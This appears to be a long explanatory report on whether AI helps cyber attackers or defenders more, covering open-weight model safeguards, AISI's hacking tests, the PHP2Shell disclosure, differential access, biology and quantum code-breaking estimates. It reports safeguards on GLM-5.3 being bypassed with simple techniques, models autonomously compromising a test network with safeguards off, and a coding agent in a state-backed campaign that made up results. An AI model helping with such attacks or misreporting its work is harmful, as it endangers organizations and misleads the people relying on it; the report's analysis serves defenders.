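This section has so far treated whoever comes second as less careful, and in mid-2026 there was good evidence for that. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). AISI also tested recent open-weight models and found that their safeguards were barely an obstacle.

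Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners (DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told reporters that, to their knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

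These precautions didn't work well. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is plausible because Z.ai's screening and monitoring can't protect copies that other people run.

Moonshot tried a precaution that remains in effect after a model is published. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the model would know less about hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. Someone with enough data and computing power could also teach the model what Moonshot left out.

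Moonshot's restraint still suggests that some followers care about safety, and not all leading companies are careful. America's xAI failed the *AI Safety Index*, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The risk of misuse may depend more on whether a developer publishes its model's weights than on how careful it is. Moonshot reports scores of 81.0 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85.7 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on what appears to be the same hacking test. An attacker deterred by Moonshot's precaution can download DeepSeek's model instead.

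## Whether the same AI helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers can use an open-weight model to exploit a flaw in a program, and defenders can use the same model to repair it. Which side gains more depends on the *offense–defense balance*, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with a given technology. The best evidence comes from computer security, because researchers can run the same attack on a practice network many times and count the successes.

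### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Some mistakes in programs let an outsider read private data or take control of a computer. Attackers and defenders both start by looking for these flaws. An attacker then writes an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender writes, tests and publishes a *patch*, which corrects the faulty code. Every organization that uses the program then has to install the patch.

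AI is already good at finding software flaws and writing patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and wrote patches for 11. Those systems used models that are now more than a year old.

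Developers can also search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program. The flaw was fixed before the new version came out, so no user ever had the faulty version or needed to install a fix.

Installation is much slower. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of the delay is sensible, since a patch can break other software and a hospital can't let its records system fail. A criminal whose exploit crashes half the time can try another target. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists defenders' need for reliability, along with bureaucracy, among the attacker's advantages.

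Speeding up the early steps for both sides can therefore leave users worse off. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 finding that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. At that pace, an organization that installs patches after 30 days would be exposed for about nine days. If AI cuts that time to two days, the organization is exposed for 28 days, even if AI also lets the developer write the patch in an hour.

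### Why investment can favor attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on how much both sides invest. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

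For software, the argument relies on a program having a limited number of flaws. If both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker can use any the defender missed. If both search thoroughly, they find nearly all the same flaws, and the defender repairs them.

In a simplified example, a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. On a fully updated computer, the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed. These number 20*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which rises until *p* reaches one half and then falls. On a computer that never gets updates, the attacker can use every flaw it finds.

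| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, updated computer | Usable flaws, computer that never gets updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 19.8 |

AI makes it easier to search for software flaws, so attackers and defenders both find a larger share of them. People who keep their computers updated face more risk until each side finds half the flaws, and less after that. People who never install updates face more risk with every improvement in AI.

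Nobody knows which row describes real software, but organizations found 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, so earlier searches had missed many.

The number of flaws also changes over time. Murphy and Stone point out that vendors keep changing their code and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. If programmers add two flaws a month and defenders find a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, the total settles at 20, because a tenth of 20 is two. Doubling the search speed would cut the total to 10. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code, and the new code is as faulty as the old, the total goes back to 20.

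This is a realistic worry. Woodward and Rogoyski describe people with little programming knowledge using AI to create software that ends up in company systems. Defenders will reach the bottom of the table only if developers' ability to check new code improves faster than their ability to produce it.

### The UK's hardest test

The best recent measurement of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and on December 1 it reported that two models had beaten the hardest, called Zero Energy.

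This network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models took control of it without human help in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

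The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. One of the main Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A setup error also let the models reach inner servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

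Even so, the result weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's claim in August that AI makes existing gaps easier to exploit but does not yet create access where basic security is sound. Zero Energy's security was much better than basic, though it is unclear how the models would have done without the setup error.

Nobody was watching the network for intruders either. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had found in March that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A security team would have a long time to notice an attack that lasted 15 hours, but it would also have to act on what it noticed. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, describes simulated attacks in which testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into two organizations. The water facility quickly detected them and shut them out, while the government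 organization failed to act on its security alerts.

Lohn's list of advantages includes one for each side. Attackers need only one success, but to achieve it they must get through every defense. If each barrier independently stops 90% of attempts, three barriers let through one attempt in a thousand. If AI then allows a thousand times as many attempts, three more barriers bring the number of successes back to where it was. Under this assumption, the defender can offset each tenfold increase in attempts by adding one barrier.

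This works only if the barriers fail independently. At Zero Energy, one setup mistake let the models skip an entire stage of the attack. An organization with six barriers and one badly configured router may effectively have fewer than six.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP powers about 71% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which maintains it, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The foundation learned in 2024 of the fault behind one of the two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell, but work on a fix "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". The foundation now wants companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026).

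In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to find flaws in PHP that could let an attacker read a web server's memory or, in some setups, take control of it. A person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, as a consultant explained in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The researchers and the PHP Foundation kept the flaws secret while they prepared patches.

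The secrecy lasted until about a day before the release. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the sequence, in Universal Time:

- On October 20, at about 15:00, the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online, without technical details.
- At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working.
- On October 21, at 03:59, Fastly saw the first scan from a tool named after the flaws.
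- At 07:41, the software company Chainguard published patched software more than six hours early.
- At 14:00, the PHP Foundation released its patches, a day earlier than it had originally planned. By then more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools.

The senders of about a third of this scanning traffic identified it as defensive, so the raw counts overstate the number of attackers. But at least one person may have known about the flaws before the patches came out. Amazon found that someone had tried to exploit them on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the patches, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Amazon doesn't know how that person learned of them.

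Servers running a supported PHP version needed only a small update that should have taken minutes. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions the developers no longer supported, and the foundation issued no patch for those. Some Linux distributors patched older versions themselves, and customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for their provider. The Metropolitan Police in London and some Dutch government services took their websites offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own guidance.

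The damage was much smaller than people had feared. ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins after about three weeks. An attacker needed detailed information about how each server arranged its memory, which is hard to get from outside. Many of the exploits circulating online came from people who had asked AI to write them and didn't know enough to make them work.

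The most serious known intrusion affected a network connected to the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes how the intruder got in through a firewall and used a stolen password to target user accounts. Patching doesn't make stolen passwords safe again, and criminals often use them weeks later, so some of the harm may not have shown up yet.

This is only one case, and luck played a part. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the 73% would have been at much greater risk if they had been easier. AI helped researchers find the flaws before any known attack, but it did not remove the causes of the long delays, which were a shortage of paid staff before the patch and old software after it.

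### Organizations that cannot keep up

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organizations that run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 19% had given their staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

One argument is that many small organizations have been safe because attacking them was not worth the trouble. Skilled attackers are scarce, and they can earn more from bigger targets. If a small clinic would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 5% chance of working, an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A criminal whose time costs $3,000 per attempt would leave the clinic alone, but one who can rent an AI agent for $168 would attack it, and could attack thousands of similar clinics at the same time.

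There is some evidence that AI is replacing this scarce labor. In 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent against roughly thirty organizations, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded. The agent also made up results, so the operators had to check its work.

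The argument depends on trailing-edge organizations continuing to lag. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that large technology companies' security spending partly protects their customers, so a clinic that moves its records to a well-run cloud service gets much of that protection without hiring anyone. Organizations also tend to spend much more on security after an attack, which helps them with the next one, but many will have been attacked before they improve.

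Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, made a similar prediction in October 2025, in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. He expected "quite a painful correction" for firms that can't use AI for defense, but a far better situation in the end. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point applied to a whole economy, where organizations reach it at different times.

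The NCSC now advises organizations to patch within hours, according to Help Net Security. It says it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. It also expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. That leaves the two-thirds of businesses that had no policy of patching within two weeks with months to speed up.

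### Giving defenders access first

Developers can give defenders an advantage by letting them use a powerful model before attackers can get anything similar, an approach usually called *differential access*. A developer might offer a weak model to everyone, a stronger one to people who prove their identity and accept monitoring, and the strongest only to a few vetted organizations.

Choosing those organizations is difficult. A company that maintains popular software can protect millions of people with one patch and has the staff to use the model well. A small hospital may need protection more, but it may have nobody who can operate the model, and attackers might steal its access. A government agency or security company could instead run the model for the hospital, look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and tell the hospital what to fix.

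Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April is the main test so far. The 10,000 vulnerabilities show that selected defenders can find flaws quickly with such a model, but not how many flaws the developers repaired or how many users installed the repairs before open-weight models caught up. By the earlier arithmetic, publishing a patch can even hurt people who never install it, because attackers can study the patch.

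Users of restricted models can also lose access to them. In June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski discuss the case at length). A provider can't disable an open-weight model that a criminal has already downloaded.

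OpenAI released Astra to the public in September, with filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. Filters therefore need to be combined with monitoring that detects failed attempts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

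The secrecy before the PHP release was a small version of the same idea, and it failed in the last day because of several separate mistakes. Each additional organization that learns a secret can protect more people but, as in the unilateralist's curse, also adds another chance of a leak. This favors giving early access to a few companies whose patches reach many users automatically.

### Why biology is different

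Defenders against disease also have to find a weakness, develop a remedy and get it to people, but most of these steps take far longer than in software. Scientists designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, but people outside clinical trials didn't receive it until that December. Better AI could have saved at most a few days of design work. Testing the vaccine in people, manufacturing it and getting approval took the other eleven months.

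A programmer can test a patch in seconds, but a vaccine developer has to wait for cells, animals and volunteers to respond. Poor countries also waited much longer than rich ones for COVID-19 vaccines, just as poorly funded organizations are the last to install patches.

Attacks are harder in biology too. Murphy and Stone point out that someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, while making a biological weapon requires a laboratory. AI can give advice but can't supply the materials, and sellers of those materials can check who is buying. In the exposure-window formula, attacks are frequent in software and rare in biology. Defenders can close a software window in days if they try, but a biological window lasts many months, during which a single attack could spread around the world by itself.

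The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it was still uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in computer security. It described a harder tradeoff for developers in biology, where the abilities that could help someone make a weapon also speed up medical research, so restricting them can slow that research.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful outcome for software also has no clear equivalent in medicine, because people can't harden the body as they can code. Measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as filtering indoor air, come closer, because builders can install them before anyone knows which disease is coming.

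## Which problems quantum computers speed up, and how large a machine each needs

Quantum computers could help attackers read encrypted messages and help chemists design drugs and catalysts. Both uses need far larger and more reliable machines than anyone has built. Which comes first depends partly on how large a machine each needs and partly on whether ordinary computers can already do the job well enough.

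### Factoring and discrete logarithms

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a fast quantum method for solving two problems whose difficulty protects much of the internet's traffic. The encryption system RSA relies on factoring being hard, and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer system, relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard.

Shor's method factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the small example of factoring 77. Dividing successive powers of a number such as 18 by 77 leaves remainders of 18, 16, 57 and so on. The remainder reaches 1 at the thirtieth power, and then the sequence repeats. Half of 30 is 15, and 18¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 43. The numbers on either side of 43 are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares the factor 11. Some starting numbers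 fail, such as 15, whose remainders repeat every five steps. Five is odd and can't be halved to a whole number, so a different starting number is needed.

An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the repeat, which is far too long to count when the number has 617 digits, as in RSA-2048. A quantum computer puts one group of qubits into a combination of all the exponents at once and computes the matching remainders in another group. In the example, exponents that give the same remainder are 30 apart. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes add up near multiples of 1/30 and almost cancel elsewhere. Reading the qubits gives one of those multiples. A result of 7/30 shows that the repeat length is 30, but 6/30 simplifies to 1/5, which loses the 30, so the calculation may need several runs.

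In elliptic-curve cryptography, your private key is a number *m*, and you publish the point on a curve that you reach by adding a starting point to itself *m* times. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's method to recover *m* from the published point. The best known attack on a 256-bit curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a trillion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, about ten billion years. Decades of searching have not produced a fast method for ordinary computers, though nobody has proved that one is impossible. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes quantum circuits from Google for Shor's method that need at most 90 million of the most demanding operations.

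Elliptic curves became popular partly because their keys are short. Against ordinary computers, a 256-bit curve is about as secure as RSA with a 3,072-bit key (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*). The short key is a weakness against a quantum computer, because Shor's method needs fewer steps to break it.

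### Molecules and materials

Chemists want to know how much energy a molecule's electrons have, because energy differences determine which reactions happen and how fast. Electrons influence one another, so a full description has to cover every way they can occupy the available places, called orbitals.

The usual test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The most widely used model of it has 113 electrons and 76 orbitals. Each orbital has room for two electrons, so a quantum computer can represent the model with 152 reliable qubits, plus working space. An ordinary computer that stored every amplitude could need up to 2¹⁵² numbers, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵.

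The quantum method, phase estimation, begins with a guess at the electrons' lowest-energy state. Each amplitude has an angle, called its phase. In a state with a definite energy, the phase turns at a rate proportional to that energy, and the computer measures this rate. The chance of getting the lowest energy equals the squared overlap between the guess and the true state, which measures how alike they are. A guess with a squared overlap of one half needs about two runs, and a bad guess may need millions.

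This is why quantum computers have a less certain advantage in chemistry than in code breaking. Ordinary computers also do well when a good guess is available, and Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* that nobody has established a general exponential quantum advantage in chemistry. Both kinds of computer usually aim for "chemical accuracy", an error of about one kilocalorie per mole, which changes a predicted reaction rate about fivefold at room temperature.

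### What error correction costs

Many designers assume that physical qubits make one error in a thousand operations. A calculation with 90 million steps would fail almost immediately on such qubits, so engineers spread the state of each logical qubit over many physical ones.

The machine repeatedly measures whether groups of qubits agree with one another, because reading the qubits directly would destroy the state. Each round of measurements is called a cycle. An ordinary program called a decoder uses the results to work out which qubits have probably gone wrong. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, but above it the extra qubits add more errors than they remove.

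In the best-studied scheme, the surface code, physical qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbors. A number *d*, the code's distance, sets the level of protection, and each logical qubit takes about 2*d*² physical ones. A common rule of thumb puts the logical error rate per cycle at

0.1 × (*p*/0.01)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate. If *p* is 0.001, raising *d* by two cuts the logical error rate tenfold. At *d* = 27, the rate is about one in 10¹⁵, and each logical qubit takes about 1,458 physical ones. That is the distance at which *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reproduces an earlier FeMoco estimate by Low and colleagues.

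Other schemes use far fewer qubits. Lasers can move individual atoms during a calculation, so an error check can compare qubits that began far apart. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes codes for such machines, one of which stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, fewer than four atoms per logical qubit. These machines are slower, though. Cain and colleagues assume a cycle of one millisecond, a thousand times longer than the usual assumption for superconducting circuits.

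Calculating with data takes more work than storing it. The most demanding common operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Arithmetic needs a great many Toffoli gates, and the machine must prepare special states for each one in areas called factories. In the RSA-2048 design of Pappalardo and colleagues, each gate takes about 37 microseconds on average, enough time for an ordinary processor to do tens of thousands of simple operations.

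### Why quantum search comes later

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching an unsorted list. It starts with all *N* options at equal amplitude. Each step turns the state by an angle of about 2/√*N* toward the right answer. The state has to turn about a quarter circle, or π/2, so the search takes about (π/4)√*N* steps, while an ordinary search takes up to *N*. This speedup is called quadratic because the number of ordinary steps grows roughly as the square of the number of quantum ones.

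Grover's search needs about 785,000 steps for a list of 10¹² options, which takes 13 minutes at a millisecond per step. One ordinary processor that checks an option every nanosecond needs 17 minutes for the whole list, and on average finds the answer in half that time. A thousand such processors can check the whole list in one second.

A millisecond per step is also optimistic. At 37 microseconds per Toffoli gate, only 27 gates can run in a row in that time, and a standard method of adding two 64-bit numbers takes 62.

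Quantum search does catch up with ordinary computers as lists get longer. Assuming the same speeds, one quantum computer matches a thousand ordinary processors on a list of about 6 × 10¹⁷ options, which either would take a week to search. Against a million processors, it breaks even only on a search that takes about 20 years. Adding more machines helps quantum search less than ordinary search, because a hundred quantum computers, each searching a hundredth of the list, finish only ten times sooner than one.

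Babbush and colleagues therefore conclude that Grover's search does not threaten Bitcoin mining, which is a race to find numbers by trial and error. The same arithmetic weakens the case for many proposed uses in optimization and machine learning. Hardware could improve, but a quantum computer would have to become thousands of times faster to compete with a large data center on an ordinary search.

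### The machines that exist

Quantinuum's Helios quantum computer uses 98 charged atoms as qubits. In October 2026 Quantinuum reported about five uncorrected errors per million correction cycles, a tenth of its figure from the month before, according to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. Each increase in the error-correcting code's protection cut the errors about twelvefold. Operations between logical qubits, which any useful calculation needs, still go wrong more often.

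Breaking RSA-2048 requires an error rate of around one in 10¹² per logical qubit per cycle. Starting from five in a million, Quantinuum would need to increase its error protection seven more times, if each increase still cut errors twelvefold. Each increase takes more physical qubits.

IBM and the University of Chicago reported 70 logical qubits in July 2026, about a seventeenth of the 1,200 that Google's smallest circuit for elliptic curves uses. RQS's *A Potential Quantum Leap* (2025) describes how Harvard, the University of Maryland and others showed error correction below the threshold in a system of 448 atoms. Another group has trapped 6,100 atoms but has not yet calculated with them.

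Several companies have set targets for the end of the decade. QuEra plans to offer a machine called Libra through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in 2028, with more than 256 logical qubits and one error per million operations, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Weekly Digest*. AWS calls machines of this scale "the starting line". Quantinuum expects its Apollo machine by 2029, and IBM plans a machine for the same year with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates.

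IBM's target machine would run enough gates to break a 256-bit elliptic curve with Google's circuits, but it would have only a sixth of the logical qubits they require. Libra would have about a fifth of the required qubits and run a small fraction of the required gates. Companies often miss such targets, and the size of the machine required also keeps changing.

### How large a machine each job needs

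Two of the newest estimates use *cat qubits*, superconducting circuits that make bit flips, errors that turn 0 into 1 or the reverse, very rare. The other basic kind of error is a phase flip, which changes the relation between the two amplitudes. Because the hardware suppresses bit flips, engineers can use a simple code against phase flips, and each logical qubit needs fewer physical ones. Pappalardo and colleagues made the code-breaking estimates, and Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) made the chemistry ones in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*. Both teams are largely from Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits.

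Two of the table's FeMoco estimates are for the same hardware but use different models, one with 54 orbitals and the other with 76. P450 is an enzyme that breaks down many drugs in the body, and the ruthenium catalysts make carbon dioxide react with hydrogen.

| Job | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Run time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting, one error in 1,000 | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Babbush and colleagues |
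| 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms, 1 ms cycle | About 26,000 | 10 days | Cain and colleagues |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Cat qubits, 1 µs cycle, no bit flips | 29,588 | 1 hour | Pappalardo and colleagues |
| RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | About 1 million | 1 week | Cain and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| RSA-2048 | Iceberg Quantum's design, one error in 1,000 | About 72,000 | 3.7 days | Lupa.cz |
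| RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms, 1 ms cycle | About 102,000 | 97 days | Cain and colleagues |
| RSA-2048 | Cat qubits, 1 µs cycle, no bit flips | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Pappalardo and colleagues |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Surface code | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours | *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Trapped ions, 0.1 ms cycle | 15.7 million | 33 hours | Koh and colleagues |
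| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Cat qubits, 1 µs cycle, no bit flips | 7,462 | 3.3 days | Kroell and colleagues |
| FeMoco, 54 orbitals | Cat qubits, 1 µs cycle, no bit flips | 6,808 | 23.6 hours | Kroell and colleagues |
| P450 | Trapped ions, 0.1 ms cycle | 14.8 million | 21 hours | Koh and colleagues |
| Ruthenium catalysts | Trapped ions, 0.1 ms cycle | 5.4–18.1 million | 1–8.7 days | Koh and colleagues |

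Nobody has run any of these calculations, and much of the spread in the estimates comes from assumptions about hardware. The cat-qubit estimates for RSA-2048 assume that a physical qubit can go about a hundred years without a bit flip. Pappalardo and colleagues say even two months would be far beyond anything measured so far. They estimate the machine would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 22,593 if bit flips came about once an hour. For the smaller FeMoco model, weaker protection against bit flips raises the estimate from 6,808 qubits to about 12,000.

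Designers can also trade machine size against running time. With 610,530 cat qubits, the RSA-2048 run takes 1.25 hours instead of 3.14 days. Cain and colleagues' smallest machine for elliptic curves has about 10,000 atoms, but their designs differ in speed by a factor of roughly a hundred. The fastest takes ten days, so the slowest would take nearly three years. A machine that small would have to run without a fatal error throughout.

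A quantum computer's speed affects which attacks it can carry out. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast machines, such as superconducting ones, from slow ones that use atoms or ions. A fast machine could break the key behind a Bitcoin payment while the payment is waiting for confirmation, but a slow one could attack only keys that have been public for a long time, such as those of abandoned accounts.

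### Ordinary computers and the chemistry targets

For years FeMoco was the standard example of a molecule too hard for ordinary computers to simulate. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated the energy of its 76-orbital model without a quantum computer (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). They found that the electrons have a very large number of possible arrangements, each fairly simple, so the difficulty was mostly in ranking them. They began with 78,750 rough guesses, kept 840, and recalculated the best of those with increasingly accurate methods.

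The final step used two methods whose errors have different causes. Neither was accurate enough at the sizes the team could run, so they extended the trend in each set of results toward the exact answer. The two estimates differed by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. Zhai and colleagues give a more cautious range of ±1.25 kilocalories per mole, since no formal theory shows that the trends continue as assumed.

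They calculated that the main steps would take less than a minute on the Frontier supercomputer at its full theoretical speed. The comparable quantum estimate was 8.6 hours. A classical calculation to the same accuracy without extrapolation would take about 23 hours on Frontier, again under ideal conditions. Kroell and colleagues, who want to sell quantum computers for this work, now treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs rather than a demonstration of quantum advantage.

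Koh and colleagues compared the costs of using quantum and ordinary computers for seven models, including FeMoco, P450 and three versions of ruthenium catalysts. They priced an hour on a whole quantum computer at $7,000, the rate for reserving an existing 36-qubit machine, which is very generous to quantum computing because the calculations need millions of qubits. Ordinary computers were still cheaper for six of the seven models. To be cheaper for even one of those six, the quantum computer would have had to cost less than $1,388 an hour. For one ruthenium model, it would have had to cost less than about 11 cents an hour.

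FeMoco was the exception, with a break-even price between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how one projects the cost of the calculation on ordinary computers. At the same prices, the computing time that Zhai and colleagues used would cost about $116,000. A 33-hour quantum run would cost about $232,000, and an 8.6-hour run on a faster design about $60,000.

Ordinary methods can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Koh and colleagues found that published energies for P450 were too high by as much as 20 times the margin for chemical accuracy. The calculations had settled on the wrong state but passed all the usual convergence tests. A quantum computer would provide an independent check, but chemists often take its starting guess from the same ordinary calculations, so a bad guess could make both results wrong.

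AI also competes with quantum computers on these problems. Koh and colleagues cite a FeMoco calculation with QiankunNet, which uses a neural network to represent the electrons and ran for 1.75 hours on 1,280 computers. Zhai and colleagues expect that chemists can combine accurate ordinary calculations with machine learning to study how nitrogenase works. If so, AI trained on a few results from long calculations could give useful answers about many similar molecules before a large quantum computer exists. Koh and colleagues suggest looking instead at problems where ordinary methods do worse, such as the motion of electrons over time.

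### Circuits designed by AI

Better circuits also reduce the size of the machine needed for a job. Many groups worked for eight years to cut the estimate for FeMoco from about 50 trillion Toffoli gates in 2017 to about 340 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. AI now does some of this circuit design.

In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra gave Claude Mythos 5 descriptions of eight building blocks for quantum programs. Claude wrote each circuit as a computer program. A separate program checked whether the circuit worked and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates, and Claude used the score to try again. In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuits used fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published designs. The product of the two fell by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry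 routine and by more than 9,100 for part of a proposed optimization algorithm.

The elliptic-curve result bears most directly on encryption. Adding two points on a curve involves a division-like operation that normally requires the computer to use qubits to store a record of its steps. After 53 hours with very little human help, Claude found a way to recover the record from the numbers themselves. One resulting circuit uses 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier design, but 12% more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other earlier designs already used fewer gates but many more qubits, so the 17-fold figure is not a general speedup.

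A second group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to redesign the complete circuit for breaking RSA-2048. Their circuit needs about 980 million Toffoli gates, compared with 6.4 billion in a leading 2025 design, but it uses 2,433 logical qubits instead of 1,435. The lowest product of qubit and gate counts fell by 70%.

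The automatic checks can miss errors that are too rare for random tests to find. Li and colleagues had to use a mathematical argument to bound one such kind of error, which has a probability of around one in ten billion. Neither team ran its circuits on quantum hardware.

The gains don't show that AI helps code breakers more than chemists, because the 17-fold reduction counts gates against one design, while the 4.1-fold reduction for chemistry counts qubits and gates together. AI also improves parts of the machine that every application needs. Harvard researchers and colleagues trained a neural-network decoder with error rates up to 17 times lower than those of existing decoders, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team receives $12 million in federal funds* (2026). The grant will pay for AI that designs error correction for particular problems in chemistry, materials and nuclear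 science, so the US government is aiming some of this work at beneficial uses.

Google tried to keep its improvements from attackers. Babbush and colleagues withheld their elliptic-curve circuits and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist, so that others could trust the estimate without learning the method. By October, Pappalardo and colleagues had openly described circuits for the same job with 1,462 logical qubits and about 58 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Secrecy therefore kept a comparable method from the public for about seven months, when nobody had a machine that could run it.

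### Which uses could come first

Judging by machine size alone, quantum computers should be able to simulate the molecule FeMoco, a chemistry problem, before they can break common encryption. Researchers at Alice & Bob, using similar hardware assumptions for each task, estimate that simulating FeMoco would take about 7,000 qubits, breaking RSA-2048 about 23,000, and breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption about 30,000.

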